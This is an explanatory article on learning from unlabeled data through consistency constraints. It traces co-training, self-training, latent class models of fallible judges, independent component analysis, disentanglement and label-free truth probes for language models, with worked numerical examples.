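# Learning without labels from consistency constraints, from self-training to probes for truth in language models

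## What it means to learn an answer that nobody supplies

Learning without labels from consistency constraints is a family of methods in statistics and machine learning for recovering correct answers from data that comes without them. An example is one item of data, such as a web page, a photograph or a sentence. Its label is the correct answer attached to it, such as "course page" or "not a course page" for a web page. A classifier is a rule, usually a trained program, that takes an example and returns a label. In most machine learning, a program searches for a classifier that reproduces the labels people gave to a set of examples, then applies it to new examples. Unlabeled data consists of examples that nobody has labeled.

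One reason to learn from unlabeled data is that labels are expensive. Blum and Mitchell (1998) pointed out in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training* that labeling web pages by hand takes human effort, while a crawler can cheaply collect millions of pages. The other reason is that sometimes nobody can supply the label, because experts disagree or because people have no way to check the answer.

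Learning without labels needs a substitute for the missing answers. A consistency constraint is a requirement that answers fit together, and a program can check it without access to the correct answers. For instance, a statement and its negation should get opposite answers, and two separate descriptions of the same thing, called views, should lead to the same answer. Blum and Mitchell built a method called co-training on the second requirement, using the text of a web page as one view and the words in the links pointing to it as the other.

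### Six web pages

Suppose a program receives two yes/no properties for each of six web pages. The first is whether the page's text mentions homework, and the second is whether the links pointing to the page mention a course. Pages 1, 2 and 3 have "yes" for both properties, and pages 4, 5 and 6 have "no" for both. Pages 1 to 3 are course pages and the others are not, but the program receives only the two columns of yes and no, without these labels or the meanings of the properties.

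A classifier that reads a single yes/no property can follow only four rules. It can answer "course" for yes and "other" for no, do the reverse, always answer "course", or always answer "other". With one classifier for the text and one for the links, there are 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of rules. If the two classifiers must agree on every page, only four pairs remain. For example, if the text classifier answers "course" for yes and "other" for no while the link classifier always answers "course", they agree on pages 1 to 3 but disagree on pages 4 to 6, so the constraint rules out that pair.

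| Labeling that survives | Pages 1–3 | Pages 4–6 | Fits the label "page 1 is a course page"? | "Course" among pages 1, 2 and 4 | "Course" among all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | course | other | yes | 2 of 3 | 3 of 6 |
| Negation | other | course | no | 1 of 3 | 3 of 6 |
| All yes | course | course | yes | 3 of 3 | 6 of 6 |
| All no | other | other | no | 0 of 3 | 0 of 6 |

Learning that page 1 is a course page rules out both the negation and the all-no labeling. Ruling out the all-yes labeling as well requires either a second label (page 4 is not a course page) or just knowing that both kinds of page occur.

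A hint can be enough to identify the intended labeling even when it is often wrong. Suppose somebody remarks that pages containing the word "handouts" are course pages more often than pages in general, and that the word appears on pages 1, 2 and 4. This hint is a poor classifier, because it misses page 3 and is wrong about page 4. But the last two columns of the table show that only the intended labeling makes "course" more common among the handouts pages than among all six. Blum and Mitchell, whose example this is, call such a hint a weakly useful predictor. For some small fixed ε, it must apply to at least a share ε of the examples and raise the chance of the wanted label by at least ε. Here the hint applies to half the pages and raises the chance from 1/2 to 2/3, so ε can be 1/6. A constant labeling always fails this test, because the chance of "course" is then the same among the handouts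 pages as among all pages.

### A second property that fits equally well

Suppose also that pages 1, 2, 4 and 5 are in English, pages 3 and 6 are in Spanish, and the links to each page are in that page's language. Language is unrelated to the intended label, since two of the three course pages and two of the three other pages are in English. Yet a classifier based on the language of the text and one based on the language of the links agree on all six pages. "English page" satisfies the constraint exactly as well as "course page" does, so the constraint gives no reason to choose between them.

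The full count of consistent labelings is even larger. Two pages with the same text, or with the same words in their links, must share a label, and so must any pages connected by a chain of such matches. Each connected group can take either label independently of the others. The first version of the example had two groups, which gives 2² = 4 labelings. The new version has four groups (pages 1 and 2, page 3, pages 4 and 5, and page 6), which gives 2⁴ = 16 labelings. These are the two constants, the course labeling, the language labeling, the negations of the course and language labelings, and ten mixtures, such as "Spanish course pages only".

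The handouts hint now favors the wrong reading. All three pages with that word are in English, compared with four of the six overall, so the hint raises the chance of "English" by 1/3 and the chance of "course" by only 1/6. This is unsurprising, since "handouts" is an English word. A label for page 3, the Spanish course page, would separate the two readings, but a label for page 1 would not, because page 1 is both a course page and in English. Choosing among all sixteen labelings takes four labels, one for each group.

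Blum and Mitchell's theory rules out the language reading by assuming that the two views are conditionally independent given the label. This means that once the label is known, neither view gives any further information about the other, so P(view 1 | view 2, label) = P(view 1 | label). Under that assumption, they observe, the only labelings that keep the two views in agreement are the intended one, its negation, all-positive and all-negative, as listed in the table above. The Spanish pages break the assumption because Spanish text on a course page always comes with Spanish links, so the text gives information about the links even when the label is known.

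Blum and Mitchell at first found it somewhat plausible that the two views of a web page are independent given its label, since different people usually write a page and the links to it. They then remarked that their own theorem makes this assumption seem less plausible, because so much follows from it. If it holds, a program with one weak hint and a type of classifier it can learn from noisy labels can learn the rest from unlabeled data alone. Unlabeled data can also expose some violations of the assumption. If the views were independent given a yes/no label, enough pages would join into at most two groups, so four groups that stay separate however many pages are added refute the assumption. They don't reveal which of the sixteen possible labelings of the groups was intended.

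### Why more data does not help

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable when the data and the stated assumptions allow only one value for it. In the first version of the example, the split into pages 1–3 and pages 4–6 is identifiable if we assume that both labels occur, but the data don't determine which half is "course". Swapping the names "course" and "other" throughout leaves the two classifiers agreeing exactly as often as before. Such a change, which leaves every constraint equally satisfied, is called a symmetry. More pages of the same two types would not remove it. Choosing between the solutions requires a symmetry breaker, which is extra information that picks one of several solutions that fit equally well, such as the label of page 1 or the remark about handouts.

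Xu and Kanan (2026), in *More Data Cannot Break a Symmetry*, tested this on a matching problem. Two sources each provide a table of how different every pair of colours looks, and a program must use only these tables to match the colours in one source to those in the other. If the colours are nine hues spaced evenly around the colour circle, turning the circle by one step leaves every pairwise difference unchanged, so all nine rotations fit equally well. On a simulated ring of this kind, raising the number of search restarts from 5 to 320 reduced the error only from 0.638 to 0.623. With nine irregularly placed colours, the program found the right match at every number of restarts. Adding more hues on the same circle, up to 72, did not remove the symmetry, but varying the colours' saturation and brightness did. Choosing the nine colours with this in mind cut gross mismatches from 75% to 2%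 across 93 representations taken from vision models.

With human judgments of the nine evenly spaced hues, the program did find the right match, in 62% of runs with a small search budget and in all runs with a large one. People do not perceive the colour circle as perfectly even, and that unevenness broke the symmetry. So in real applications, a symmetry in the idealised problem may be absent from the data, and a method may work for a reason that is not part of its stated constraint.

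### Three ways to satisfy the rule and miss the answer

The wrong labelings of the six pages are of three kinds, and they call for different remedies.

Swapped names are the mildest error. The classifier has found the right groups but attached the wrong words to them, so it scores zero out of six. The same problem arises wherever people sort things without labels. *Bayesian Community Detection* (2016), a statistical paper on dividing a network's members into classes based on their connections, therefore counts a method as successful if it recovers the classes, even if their names are shuffled. There are two ways to name two classes and 120 ways to name five, but one labeled example per class is always enough to match the names to the classes.

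A classifier that ignores its input and always gives the same answer satisfies any rule that only requires agreement. Dasgupta and Ng (2014), in *Which Clustering Do You Want?*, explain how spectral clustering, a common way of grouping documents, deals with this problem. The method splits a collection into two parts with little similarity between them. Putting every document into one group meets that goal perfectly, so a side condition forbids it. Cutting off one odd document nearly meets it too, so the usual formula divides the similarity between the parts by each part's total similarity to the whole collection, which penalizes tiny groups. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, faced the same problem when they had a language model (a neural network that learns to predict the next word of a text) label its own data. Giving every item the same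 label made each label easy to predict from the others. They prevented this with simple rules, for example that two different answers to one maths problem cannot both be true.

A ban on constant answers also assumes that the correct answers vary, which can be false. If all six pages were course pages, labeling them all yes would be correct. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built training sets in which 99% or even 100% of the computer command sequences were harmless, as one would expect when looking for rare attacks. None of the techniques they tried coped reliably with this kind of imbalance.

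The hardest failure to notice is when a classifier learns a real feature other than the intended one. The language classifier in the example is confident and consistent, and it would keep working on new pages, but it sorts them by language. It matches the intended labels on three of the six pages, and swapping its label names still gives three matches. Dasgupta and Ng describe the same problem with film reviews. Reviewers spend most of their words on the plot and may give their verdict only at the end, so a program that groups reviews by their words will tend to sort them by plot when the user wanted favourable and unfavourable. Which feature the program finds depends on salience, meaning how strongly the feature stands out in the data. Their remedy is to extract several candidate groupings, show the user a few typical words from each and let her choose. She labels no documents, but she still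 has to choose the distinction she cares about, because the documents don't contain that information.

### Why the question returned with language models

As a language model processes a sentence, it computes long lists of internal numbers called activations. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 4,096 of them for each word or piece of a word at each of its 32 layers. A probe is a small classifier that reads some property from these numbers. The common linear kind multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products and converts the sum into a probability. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained such probes on labeled sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" and could tell true from false almost perfectly, even from early layers. For simple facts, activations seem to encode something close to truth. But there are no good labels for training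 a probe on questions that people cannot answer reliably. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) argued that a model trained to imitate people may reproduce their mistakes, and that a model trained to earn high ratings may make errors that the raters cannot detect. They proposed contrast-consistent search, which trains a probe without labels by requiring it to give confident and opposite answers to a statement and its negation.

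All the difficulties with the six pages apply here too. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that any yes/no feature of the questions can satisfy the consistency requirement perfectly. Canavan and colleagues ran a range of label-free methods on public statements that have both a factual rating and a political leaning. Most of the methods sorted the statements by politics, even when the prompt asked for factual correctness.

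## Machines that label their own data and judges nobody can check, 1965 to 1995

The simplest substitute for missing labels is a machine's own answers. Scudder (1965), in *Probability of error of some adaptive pattern-recognition machines*, analysed a device for detecting a fixed but unknown pattern that appears at random in noisy signals. Scudder showed that when a teacher supplies the right answers, the device converges to a matched filter, the best possible detector for the task, which compares each signal with a stored copy of the pattern. When the device learns from its own output instead, it does not converge to the matched filter, but he calculated that in any practical case it performs almost as well.

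Researchers now call this procedure self-training or decision-directed learning. The survey *Self-Training* (2022) describes the usual loop. A program trains a classifier on a small labeled set, uses it to label some of the unlabeled data, and trains a new classifier on the old and new labels. It repeats these steps until it can't label any more examples. Deep learning researchers later revived the loop under the name pseudo-labels.

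### How one wrong label leads to others

Suppose a device sorts pulses into weak and strong by their height. It starts with one labeled pulse of each kind, a weak one of height 20 and a strong one of height 50. It keeps the average height of each kind and puts the boundary halfway between the averages, at 35.

The device receives a weak pulse of height 36 and labels it strong, which lowers the strong average to 43 and the boundary to 31.5. The next pulse is also weak and has height 33. The original boundary would have sorted it correctly, but the device now labels it strong, and the boundary falls to 29.8. The device then mislabels a weak pulse of height 30 as strong. If a teacher had corrected the first mistake, the weak average would have risen to 28 and the boundary to 39, and the device would have labeled the next two pulses correctly.

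The device can't find these mistakes by checking its labels against its own rule, because all four pulses labeled strong lie above its final boundary of 28.6 and the one labeled weak lies below it. A run of truly strong pulses would push the boundary up again, so early errors need not be permanent. But if the heights of the two kinds overlap, some weak pulses will always land above the boundary and some strong ones below it, so the averages will stay distorted however many pulses arrive.

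The trouble arises partly because the device treats the pulse of height 36 as certainly strong, although it barely exceeded the threshold. The machine in Fralick's *Learning to recognize patterns without a teacher* (1967) avoids such firm decisions by keeping a probability distribution over the unknown quantities, such as the amplitude of a signal in random noise, and updating it recursively with each observation. But the designer must know the statistical form of the signal and the noise in advance, so that the machine has only a finite set of numbers left to learn.

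### Estimating each judge's errors without the truth

In medicine, the available answers often come from several people who disagree, and nobody can say who is right. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each person's error rates anyway. They used a latent class model, in which unseen true labels generate the answers of several fallible judges. For yes/no labels and three judges A, B and C, the model is:

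P(votes) = θ × P(A's vote | yes) × P(B's vote | yes) × P(C's vote | yes) + (1 − θ) × P(A's vote | no) × P(B's vote | no) × P(C's vote | no)

Here θ is the share of cases whose true label is "yes". Multiplying the judges' probabilities is valid only if their errors are independent given the true label. Blum and Mitchell later made the same assumption about the two views of a web page.

Expectation-maximization (EM) estimates the true labels and the judges' error rates together. It starts from a guess at the labels, finds the error rates by counting, and uses them to calculate how probable each label is. It then repeats both calculations with the updated probabilities until the numbers stop changing. The table shows EM applied to twenty cases, starting from the majority vote.

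| A | B | C | Cases | Majority vote | Chance of "yes" after one round | Chance of "yes" at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 5 | yes | 99% | 99% |
| yes | yes | no | 2 | yes | 90% | 95% |
| yes | no | yes | 2 | yes | 90% | 95% |
| no | yes | yes | 1 | yes | 64% | 28% |
| yes | no | no | 1 | no | 36% | 72% |
| no | yes | no | 2 | no | 10% | 5% |
| no | no | yes | 2 | no | 10% | 5% |
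| no | no | no | 5 | no | 1% | 1% |

The majority vote makes ten cases "yes" and ten "no". Judge A disagrees with it on one case in each ten, so A's first estimated error rate is 10%. B and C each disagree on two in each ten, so their rates are 20%. In one case, only A voted "yes". If the true label is "yes", these votes have probability 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.036, and if it is "no", 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.064. Since half the cases are "yes", the chance that this one is "yes" is 0.036 / (0.036 + 0.064) = 36%.

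In the second round, this case counts as 36% of a "yes" when EM recalculates the error rates. Its probability of being a "yes" rises to 45%, 49% and 52% over the next three rounds and eventually settles at 72%, with estimated error rates of about 5% for A and 28% for B and C. EM's final labels differ from the majority vote in two cases because A agrees with each of the others on 14 of the 20 cases, while B and C agree with each other on only 12. If A had talked to both colleagues before voting, the votes could look the same and the conclusion would be wrong.

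Dawid and Skene called EM a "slow but sure" way to get the estimates. No round lowers the likelihood, the probability that the model assigns to the observed votes. But EM can stop at a solution that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall. Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, note that this can happen when EM starts from the majority vote, and they compute a better starting point from how the judges' answers vary together.

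Dawid and Skene's data came from five anaesthetists who rated patients' fitness for surgery on a four-point scale, one of them rating every patient three times. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, counted the parameters the model has to estimate. Each anaesthetist can mistake any of four true grades for any of three others, which makes 12 error rates per person and 60 in all, plus three parameters for how common the grades are. The ratings of one patient can form 5,120 combinations, even ignoring the order of the three repeated ratings, so the data are sparse. Dawid and Skene tested how stable their estimates were by leaving out patients or anaesthetists, and warned that the usual large-sample guarantees were unlikely to hold.

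In Walter and Irwig's own example, three experienced readers examined chest X-rays of 1,692 men working in asbestos mines and mills, looking for thickening of the lining around the lungs. All three saw it in 34 men, none saw it in 1,513, and they disagreed on the other 145. Treating the majority opinion as correct gave estimated miss rates of 15%, 25% and 16% for the three readers. The latent class model raised these estimates to 24%, 36% and 25%. These figures are rough, with standard errors of 11 to 17 percentage points, because the model estimated that only about 90 of the men had the condition.

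The second reader also had the most false alarms. Walter and Irwig thought this reader might be less accurate or might be using different criteria, but they noted that the figures could also mean that the other two readers made the same mistakes as each other.

### Counting the unknowns

Such estimates first require the data to supply at least as many independent numbers as there are unknowns. A single yes/no test given to one population has three unknowns: the false-positive rate α (the share of healthy people who test positive), the false-negative rate β (the share of sick people who test negative) and the prevalence θ (the share of people who are sick). The data supply only one number, the share of positive results. Each additional test adds two unknowns, its own α and β, but doubles the number of possible result patterns. The shares of all the patterns must add up to 1, so one of them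 is always redundant.

| Design | Unknowns | Observable quantities |
|---|---|---|
| One test, one population | 3 | 1 |
| Two tests, one population | 5 | 3 |
| Three tests, one population | 7 | 7 |
| Four tests, one population | 9 | 15 |
| Two tests, two populations, same error rates | 6 | 6 |

The results of two tests in one population do not show how accurate each test is. Suppose both are positive for 40% of people, both are negative for 40%, and they disagree on the rest, 10% each way. If half the people are sick, the first test could be perfect and the second wrong for one person in five, or the second could be perfect and the first wrong for one in five. Each test could also be wrong, independently, for about 11% of people. Testing more people would make the percentages more precise but would not show which explanation is right.

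With three tests, there are as many observed quantities as unknowns, so none are left over to test the assumption that errors are independent. In the twenty cases above, for example, the final estimates reproduce the votes exactly whether or not A talked to the others. Four tests leave six spare quantities to check the assumption, although Walter and Irwig warn that the check may miss real violations. They expect shared errors to be common, because clinicians with similar training tend to misjudge the same patients. Shared errors make judges agree more than independent errors would, so the method underestimates how often the judges are wrong.

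Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed how to estimate error rates with only two tests by using two populations. If the error rates are the same in both, the second population adds three observable quantities and only one unknown, its prevalence. The prevalences must differ, or the second population repeats the information in the first. Hui and Walter compared two skin tests for tuberculosis, the standard Mantoux test and the newer Tine test, on 555 people in a school district and 1,322 in a sanatorium. They estimated prevalences of 2.7% and 71.7%, and false-negative rates of 3.4% for Mantoux and 3.1% for Tine.

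Hui and Walter could check part of this result against 362 patients whose tuberculosis a laboratory culture had proven. The two tests missed 3.0% and 3.3% of these cases, close to the estimates. This is good evidence about missed cases, though the patients came from the same sanatorium study and the check doesn't cover false positives. Hui and Walter thought it reasonable to assume independent errors for tests that work on unrelated principles, such as an X-ray and a blood test, but the assumption fits two skin tests less well.

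### Why matching the count still leaves two answers

Six equations for six unknowns do not guarantee a single solution. Hui and Walter showed that whenever (θ, α, β) fits the data, so does (1 − θ, 1 − β, 1 − α). The probability that both tests are positive shows why:

P(both positive) = θ(1 − β₁)(1 − β₂) + (1 − θ)α₁α₂

Putting in the second set of values swaps the two terms, so their sum stays the same. The same happens for every other pattern of results. In the tuberculosis data, the mirror solution makes 97.3% of the people in the school district sick, and the Mantoux test is then positive for 96.6% of healthy people and negative for 99.3% of sick people. The names are swapped as they were with the six web pages, and adding more tests or populations does not remove the mirror solution.

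Hui and Walter chose between the two solutions by assuming that the standard test has some practical value, meaning that sick people are more likely than healthy ones to test positive (1 − α₁ − β₁ > 0). The swap reverses all the tests together, so an assumption about one test is enough. Parisi and colleagues suggest a looser assumption, that most judges do better than chance. This assumption is weak, since it doesn't specify how good the judges are, but it has to come from outside the data. If most judges share a belief that is the reverse of the truth, their answers are consistent and the assumption selects the wrong solution.

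The same choice arises when engineers apply the method to software. Slote and Lee (2024), in *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data*, treat two trained classifiers as the tests and two data centers, for example, as the populations. Their formulas contain a square root that can take either sign, and they pick the sign that gives plausible error rates.

### How many labels it takes to name the parts

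If unlabeled data can determine everything about the groups except their names, a few labels should be enough to name them. Castelli and Cover worked out how few in 1995. According to *Improvability Through Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019), a survey of the theory, they assumed that the unlabeled data come from an identifiable mixture of two groups with different distributions. With unlimited unlabeled data, a program can then learn both distributions and the share of each, so it needs labels only to tell which is which.

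Suppose pulses come from two transmitters and their heights form two overlapping bell curves of equal size. One pulse in ten lies closer to the center of the other transmitter's curve, so even the best classifier errs 10% of the time. The program names the curves by a majority vote of the labeled pulses. With one labeled pulse, it swaps the names 10% of the time. A classifier with swapped names errs on 90% of pulses, so the expected error is 18%. With three, five and seven labeled pulses, the chance of a swap falls to 2.8%, 0.9% and 0.3%, and the expected error falls to 12.2%, 10.7% and 10.2%. Castelli and Cover used a likelihood ratio test, which gives more weight to labeled examples that clearly favor one naming. They also found that the error approaches that of the best possible classifier exponentially fast in the number of labels.

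The same division of labor still appears in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Informative Missing Labels in Weibull Mixture Models* (2026), which uses unlabeled data to identify the two parts of a mixture up to their order, and a few labels to determine which class each part represents.

The value of a label depends on what else is unknown. *The relative value of labeled and unlabeled samples in pattern recognition* (Castelli and Cover, 1996) covers the case where the distribution of each class is known but the proportions of the classes are not. According to *Semi-Supervised Learning* (2020), labeled and unlabeled examples then affect how fast the error falls in the same way. If it is also unknown which distribution belongs to which class, the error again falls exponentially, but only if the number of unlabeled examples grows faster than eⁿ, where n is the number of labels. For n = 10,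 eⁿ is about 22,000.

These results also require that the mixture have one component for each class and that the program be able to learn the mixture from unlabeled data. The six pages in two languages violated the first condition. *Sample Complexity of Nonparametric Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018) notes that the 1995 argument breaks down without the second.

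## Recovering hidden causes from mixtures: independent component analysis and disentanglement, 1994 to 2026

Dawid and Skene, and later Hui and Walter, looked for a single hidden quantity, the true label, behind several fallible reports. Data can also have several hidden causes at once, with every measurement mixing them. Suppose two people talk at the same time in a room with two microphones. Each microphone picks up both voices, and the nearer voice is louder. If s₁ and s₂ are the two voices at some moment, the microphones might record:

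x₁ = 2s₁ + s₂

x₂ = s₁ + 2s₂

In matrix form this is x = As, where A holds the mixing weights. Anyone who knows A can undo the mixing, since (2x₁ − x₂)/3 equals s₁ and (2x₂ − x₁)/3 equals s₂. Independent component analysis (ICA) tries to recover the voices from the recordings alone. It searches for the unmixing weights whose outputs come closest to being statistically independent, meaning that one output gives no information about the other. Independence is the method's consistency constraint, and it is a reasonable assumption about two people who are ignoring each other.

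### Why independence is enough for linear mixtures

Independence is a stronger requirement than zero correlation. Comon (1994), in *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?*, compared ICA with principal component analysis, an older method that only makes its outputs uncorrelated. Uncorrelated outputs of equal variance stay uncorrelated after any rotation, so that method cannot distinguish the sources from rotated versions of them.

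To see what independence adds, suppose two sources, s₁ and s₂, are each set to +1 or −1 by separate coin tosses. On a graph, the four pairs of values are the corners of a square. Rotating the square by 45° gives the outputs y₁ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and y₂ = (s₁ − s₂)/√2. These are uncorrelated but dependent, because y₂ is ±√2 when y₁ is 0, and 0 when y₁ is ±√2. This rotation therefore violates the independence constraint. A quarter turn satisfies it, but only swaps the sources and flips one sign.

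This argument fails for Gaussian sources, whose values follow a bell curve. The joint density of two independent Gaussian sources with variance 1 is:

p(s₁, s₂) = (1/2π) × exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2)

The density depends only on s₁² + s₂², the squared distance from the center, and a rotation doesn't change distances. The outputs are therefore still two independent Gaussians after any rotation, so every angle satisfies the constraint equally well.

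Comon showed that if A is invertible and at most one source is Gaussian, independence determines the sources up to their order and scale. The order is undetermined because numbering the speakers differently doesn't change the recordings, and the scale is undetermined because doubling s₁ and halving its weights in A produces the same recordings.

His algorithm measures dependence with cumulants, a series of statistics that starts with the mean and variance and continues with measures of a distribution's asymmetry and the heaviness of its tails. A Gaussian's cumulants beyond the variance are all zero, so they cannot determine the angle.

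### Nonlinear mixing

Many measurements depend nonlinearly on their causes, as the brightness of a pixel does on an object's position, color and lighting. The general model is x = f(s), where f can be any smooth, invertible function. Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved in 1999 that independence no longer identifies the sources in this case. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner summarize the idea in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (2018): given any two variables x₁ and x₂, one can construct a function g(x₁, x₂) that is independent of x₁.

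For example, we can replace each child's height with its percentile among children of exactly the same age. Percentiles run evenly from 0 to 100 at every age, so the percentile is independent of age. Age and percentile together determine height, so no information is lost. The same construction works in reverse, with height and the percentile of a child's age among children of the same height. The two variables in each pair are independent, and both pairs fit the data perfectly, so we can't tell from independence which pair, if either, contains the real causes.

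Similarly, a program could label the first microphone's raw recording "speaker 1" and construct a second output independent of it. Non-Gaussian sources no longer help, because f can stretch a variable into any distribution. Limiting f to simpler functions can restore identifiability, but Hyvärinen and colleagues note that such results are few and most need very restrictive conditions.

### Using a variable that changes the sources

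A comparison similar to Hui and Walter's comparison of two populations can be made for nonlinear mixtures. If the distributions of the sources change over time while the mixing function f stays the same, the differences between periods give information about the sources.

Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016), in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*, turned this into a method with four steps:

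1. Cut a recording into time segments.
2. Label every data point with the number of its segment.
3. Train a neural network to predict the segment number from the data point.
4. Apply ordinary linear ICA to the outputs of the network's last hidden layer.

The labels in the second step cost nothing, and nobody cares about predicting them. They are useful because of what the network has to compute in order to predict them. With unlimited data, a sufficiently flexible network and segments of equal length, training leads to:

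w_τ · h(x) + b_τ = log p_τ(x) − log p₁(x)

Here h(x) is the output of the last hidden layer, w_τ and b_τ are the weights for segment τ, and p_τ is the probability density of the data in that segment. The mixing function f affects both densities on the right in the same way, so its contribution cancels, leaving the difference between the sources' own densities.

Suppose the two voices are Gaussian with mean zero, and their loudness (variance) changes between segments as follows.

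| Segment | Variance of s₁ | Variance of s₂ | Log-density compared with segment 1, up to a constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | ⅜ s₁² |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | ⅜ s₂² |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | ⅜ (s₁² + s₂²) |

To tell segments 1, 2 and 3 apart, the hidden layer must contain s₁² and s₂², possibly in a linear mixture that linear ICA can undo. But if the recording contains only segments 1 and 4, the network learns only the sum s₁² + s₂². A rotation leaves this sum unchanged, so the rotational symmetry of Gaussian sources remains.

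The general condition is that the matrix of changes in the sources' parameters, with a row for each segment and a column for each source, has full column rank, so the variances of the sources must change sufficiently independently of one another. Two voices that always become louder and softer in step don't meet this condition. Hyvärinen and Morioka also proved that the signs lost by squaring can in principle be recovered for such Gaussian sources, but they warned that the procedure might be very hard to carry out. In their simulations with 20 sources, the network became harder to train as the mixing became more nonlinear.

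Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner replaced the segment number with any observed auxiliary variable u, such as the time, the previous observation, a class label, or the sound that accompanies an image. Their program learns to distinguish real pairs (x, u) from pairs in which u has been shuffled. Their Assumption of Variability requires at least 2n + 1 values of u for n sources, or five for two speakers, and the slopes and curvatures of the sources' log-densities must change across these values in 2n linearly independent ways. They considered this the only assumption in their theorem that is neither weak nor natural.

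The sources must also be independent of one another once u is known, which rules out many choices of u. For example, a u calculated from x itself can break this condition, so a program can't simply derive its auxiliary variable from the observation.

In *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019), Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues extended the theory to the variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks in which one compresses each data point into a few hidden numbers and the other reconstructs the data point from them. The hidden numbers ordinarily follow one fixed distribution, usually Gaussian. They proved that any fixed distribution leaves the model unidentifiable, again using a rotation of Gaussian variables as their example. In their version, the distribution depends on an observed variable u. If u controls k parameters of each of n hidden numbers, the theorem requires nk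 + 1 values of u whose effects on the parameters are linearly independent. For example, five hidden numbers whose mean and variance both change would need 11 values.

If the sources are Gaussian and u shifts only their means, they can't be recovered, because rotated versions of them fit the data equally well however many values u takes. But in a simulation where the theorem's condition held, with five sources and 40 time segments of 1,000 points each, the recovered sources had an average correlation above 95% with the true ones. Three autoencoders that didn't use u failed to recover the true sources.

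The time-contrastive method can fail even when the sources vary enough. Khemakhem and colleagues built a data set in which one observed variable was enough to identify the segment. The network classified the segments accurately without unmixing the sources. Their own method, which has to model all the data, did recover the sources.

The guarantee is also limited in practice because, as *I Don't Need u* (2021) points out, it assumes infinite data, an infinitely flexible model, a training run that finds the global optimum, and an approximation family that includes the true distribution of the hidden numbers. After publication, Khemakhem and colleagues found an error in their proof for discrete observations and withdrew that claim, although their experiments suggest it may still be true.

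### Disentangled representations

Machine learning researchers pursued a similar goal under the name disentanglement. A representation of an image is disentangled if each underlying factor, such as an object's size or color, has its own coordinate. Around 2017, several groups proposed variational autoencoders with an added penalty that pushes the coordinates towards independence.

In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that no such penalty can be sufficient. Any set of two or more independent continuous factors can be transformed in infinitely many ways so that every new coordinate depends on every old one but the overall distribution stays the same. For Gaussian factors, a rotation does this. Factors spread evenly between 0 and 1 can be converted to Gaussians, rotated, and converted back.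 A program given only images can't distinguish the disentangled factors from the scrambled ones, because both can generate the same images with the same frequencies.

The theorem covers all possible data sets, but they acknowledged that real images may have extra structure. A method could exploit that structure if its inductive bias, meaning its built-in preference for some solutions over others, happens to match it. To find out whether existing methods had such a bias, they trained six methods on seven image data sets, with six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices in training), for a total of 12,600 models. All the models used the same network architecture. Because the true factors were known, they could measure how disentangled each model was with six different scores.

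The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in the scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed explained the rest. A bad setting with a lucky seed often scored higher than a good setting with an unlucky one. The methods did make the sampled coordinates mostly uncorrelated, as their constraint required, but this did not reliably produce disentangled representations.

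Some of the models were good, but there was no way to recognize them without the true factors. Measures that need no labels, such as how accurately a model reconstructs images, showed no clear relation to the scores. Locatello and colleagues also tried choosing settings on a data set with known factors and reusing them elsewhere. With the same data set and score but a new seed, the chosen setting did at least as well as a randomly picked model in 80.7% of trials. The rate fell to 59.3% on a different data set, and to 54.9% when the score changed too, little better than chance. A longer version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that the scores don't always measure the same notion of disentanglement.

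### Learning from pairs

Pairs of related images supply some of the missing information. Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, studied pairs that share some factors and differ in others, like two nearby frames of a video of a robot arm. They proved that if we know how many factors differ in each pair, even without knowing which ones, any model that matches the distribution of pairs must recover the factors, up to their order and a separate rescaling of each. Contrastive learning uses a similar kind of pair, altered copies of one image, to separate content from style.

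The proof requires that, for every factor, two randomly drawn pairs have some chance of sharing that factor and no other. This is possible with three factors and one change per pair, since one pair can share color and size while another shares color and position. With four or more factors and one change per pair, any two pairs have at least two shared factors in common, so the condition fails. Yet on images of a real robot arm, the method worked better when fewer factors changed. The theorem therefore doesn't fully explain why the method works, and the paper acknowledges that the theorem's assumptions may not hold in practice.

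Their algorithm doesn't need the number of changed factors either. For each pair, it compares the two encodings coordinate by coordinate and sets a threshold halfway between the largest and smallest differences. It treats every coordinate below the threshold as shared and averages its two values.

Across five data sets, the researchers compared 6,000 models trained on pairs with 9,000 trained on single images, and the models trained on pairs were consistently better. It was also easier to choose a good model from among them without knowing the true factors, because low reconstruction error on the pairs went with good disentanglement. However, an older method that was given one changed factor, and assumed no others had changed, got worse when others had. All the pairs came from data sets whose factors the researchers could control. They left the harder case of real data with unknown factors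 to future work.

### Identifying concepts inside language models

Researchers have recently asked the same question about the activations of language models. They often change a model's behavior by adding a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers, to its activations at one layer. To make a model more formal, for example, they can subtract its average activations on informal prompts from its average activations on formal prompts, then add the difference as it writes. Even if this works, it doesn't establish that the vector is how the model represents formality.

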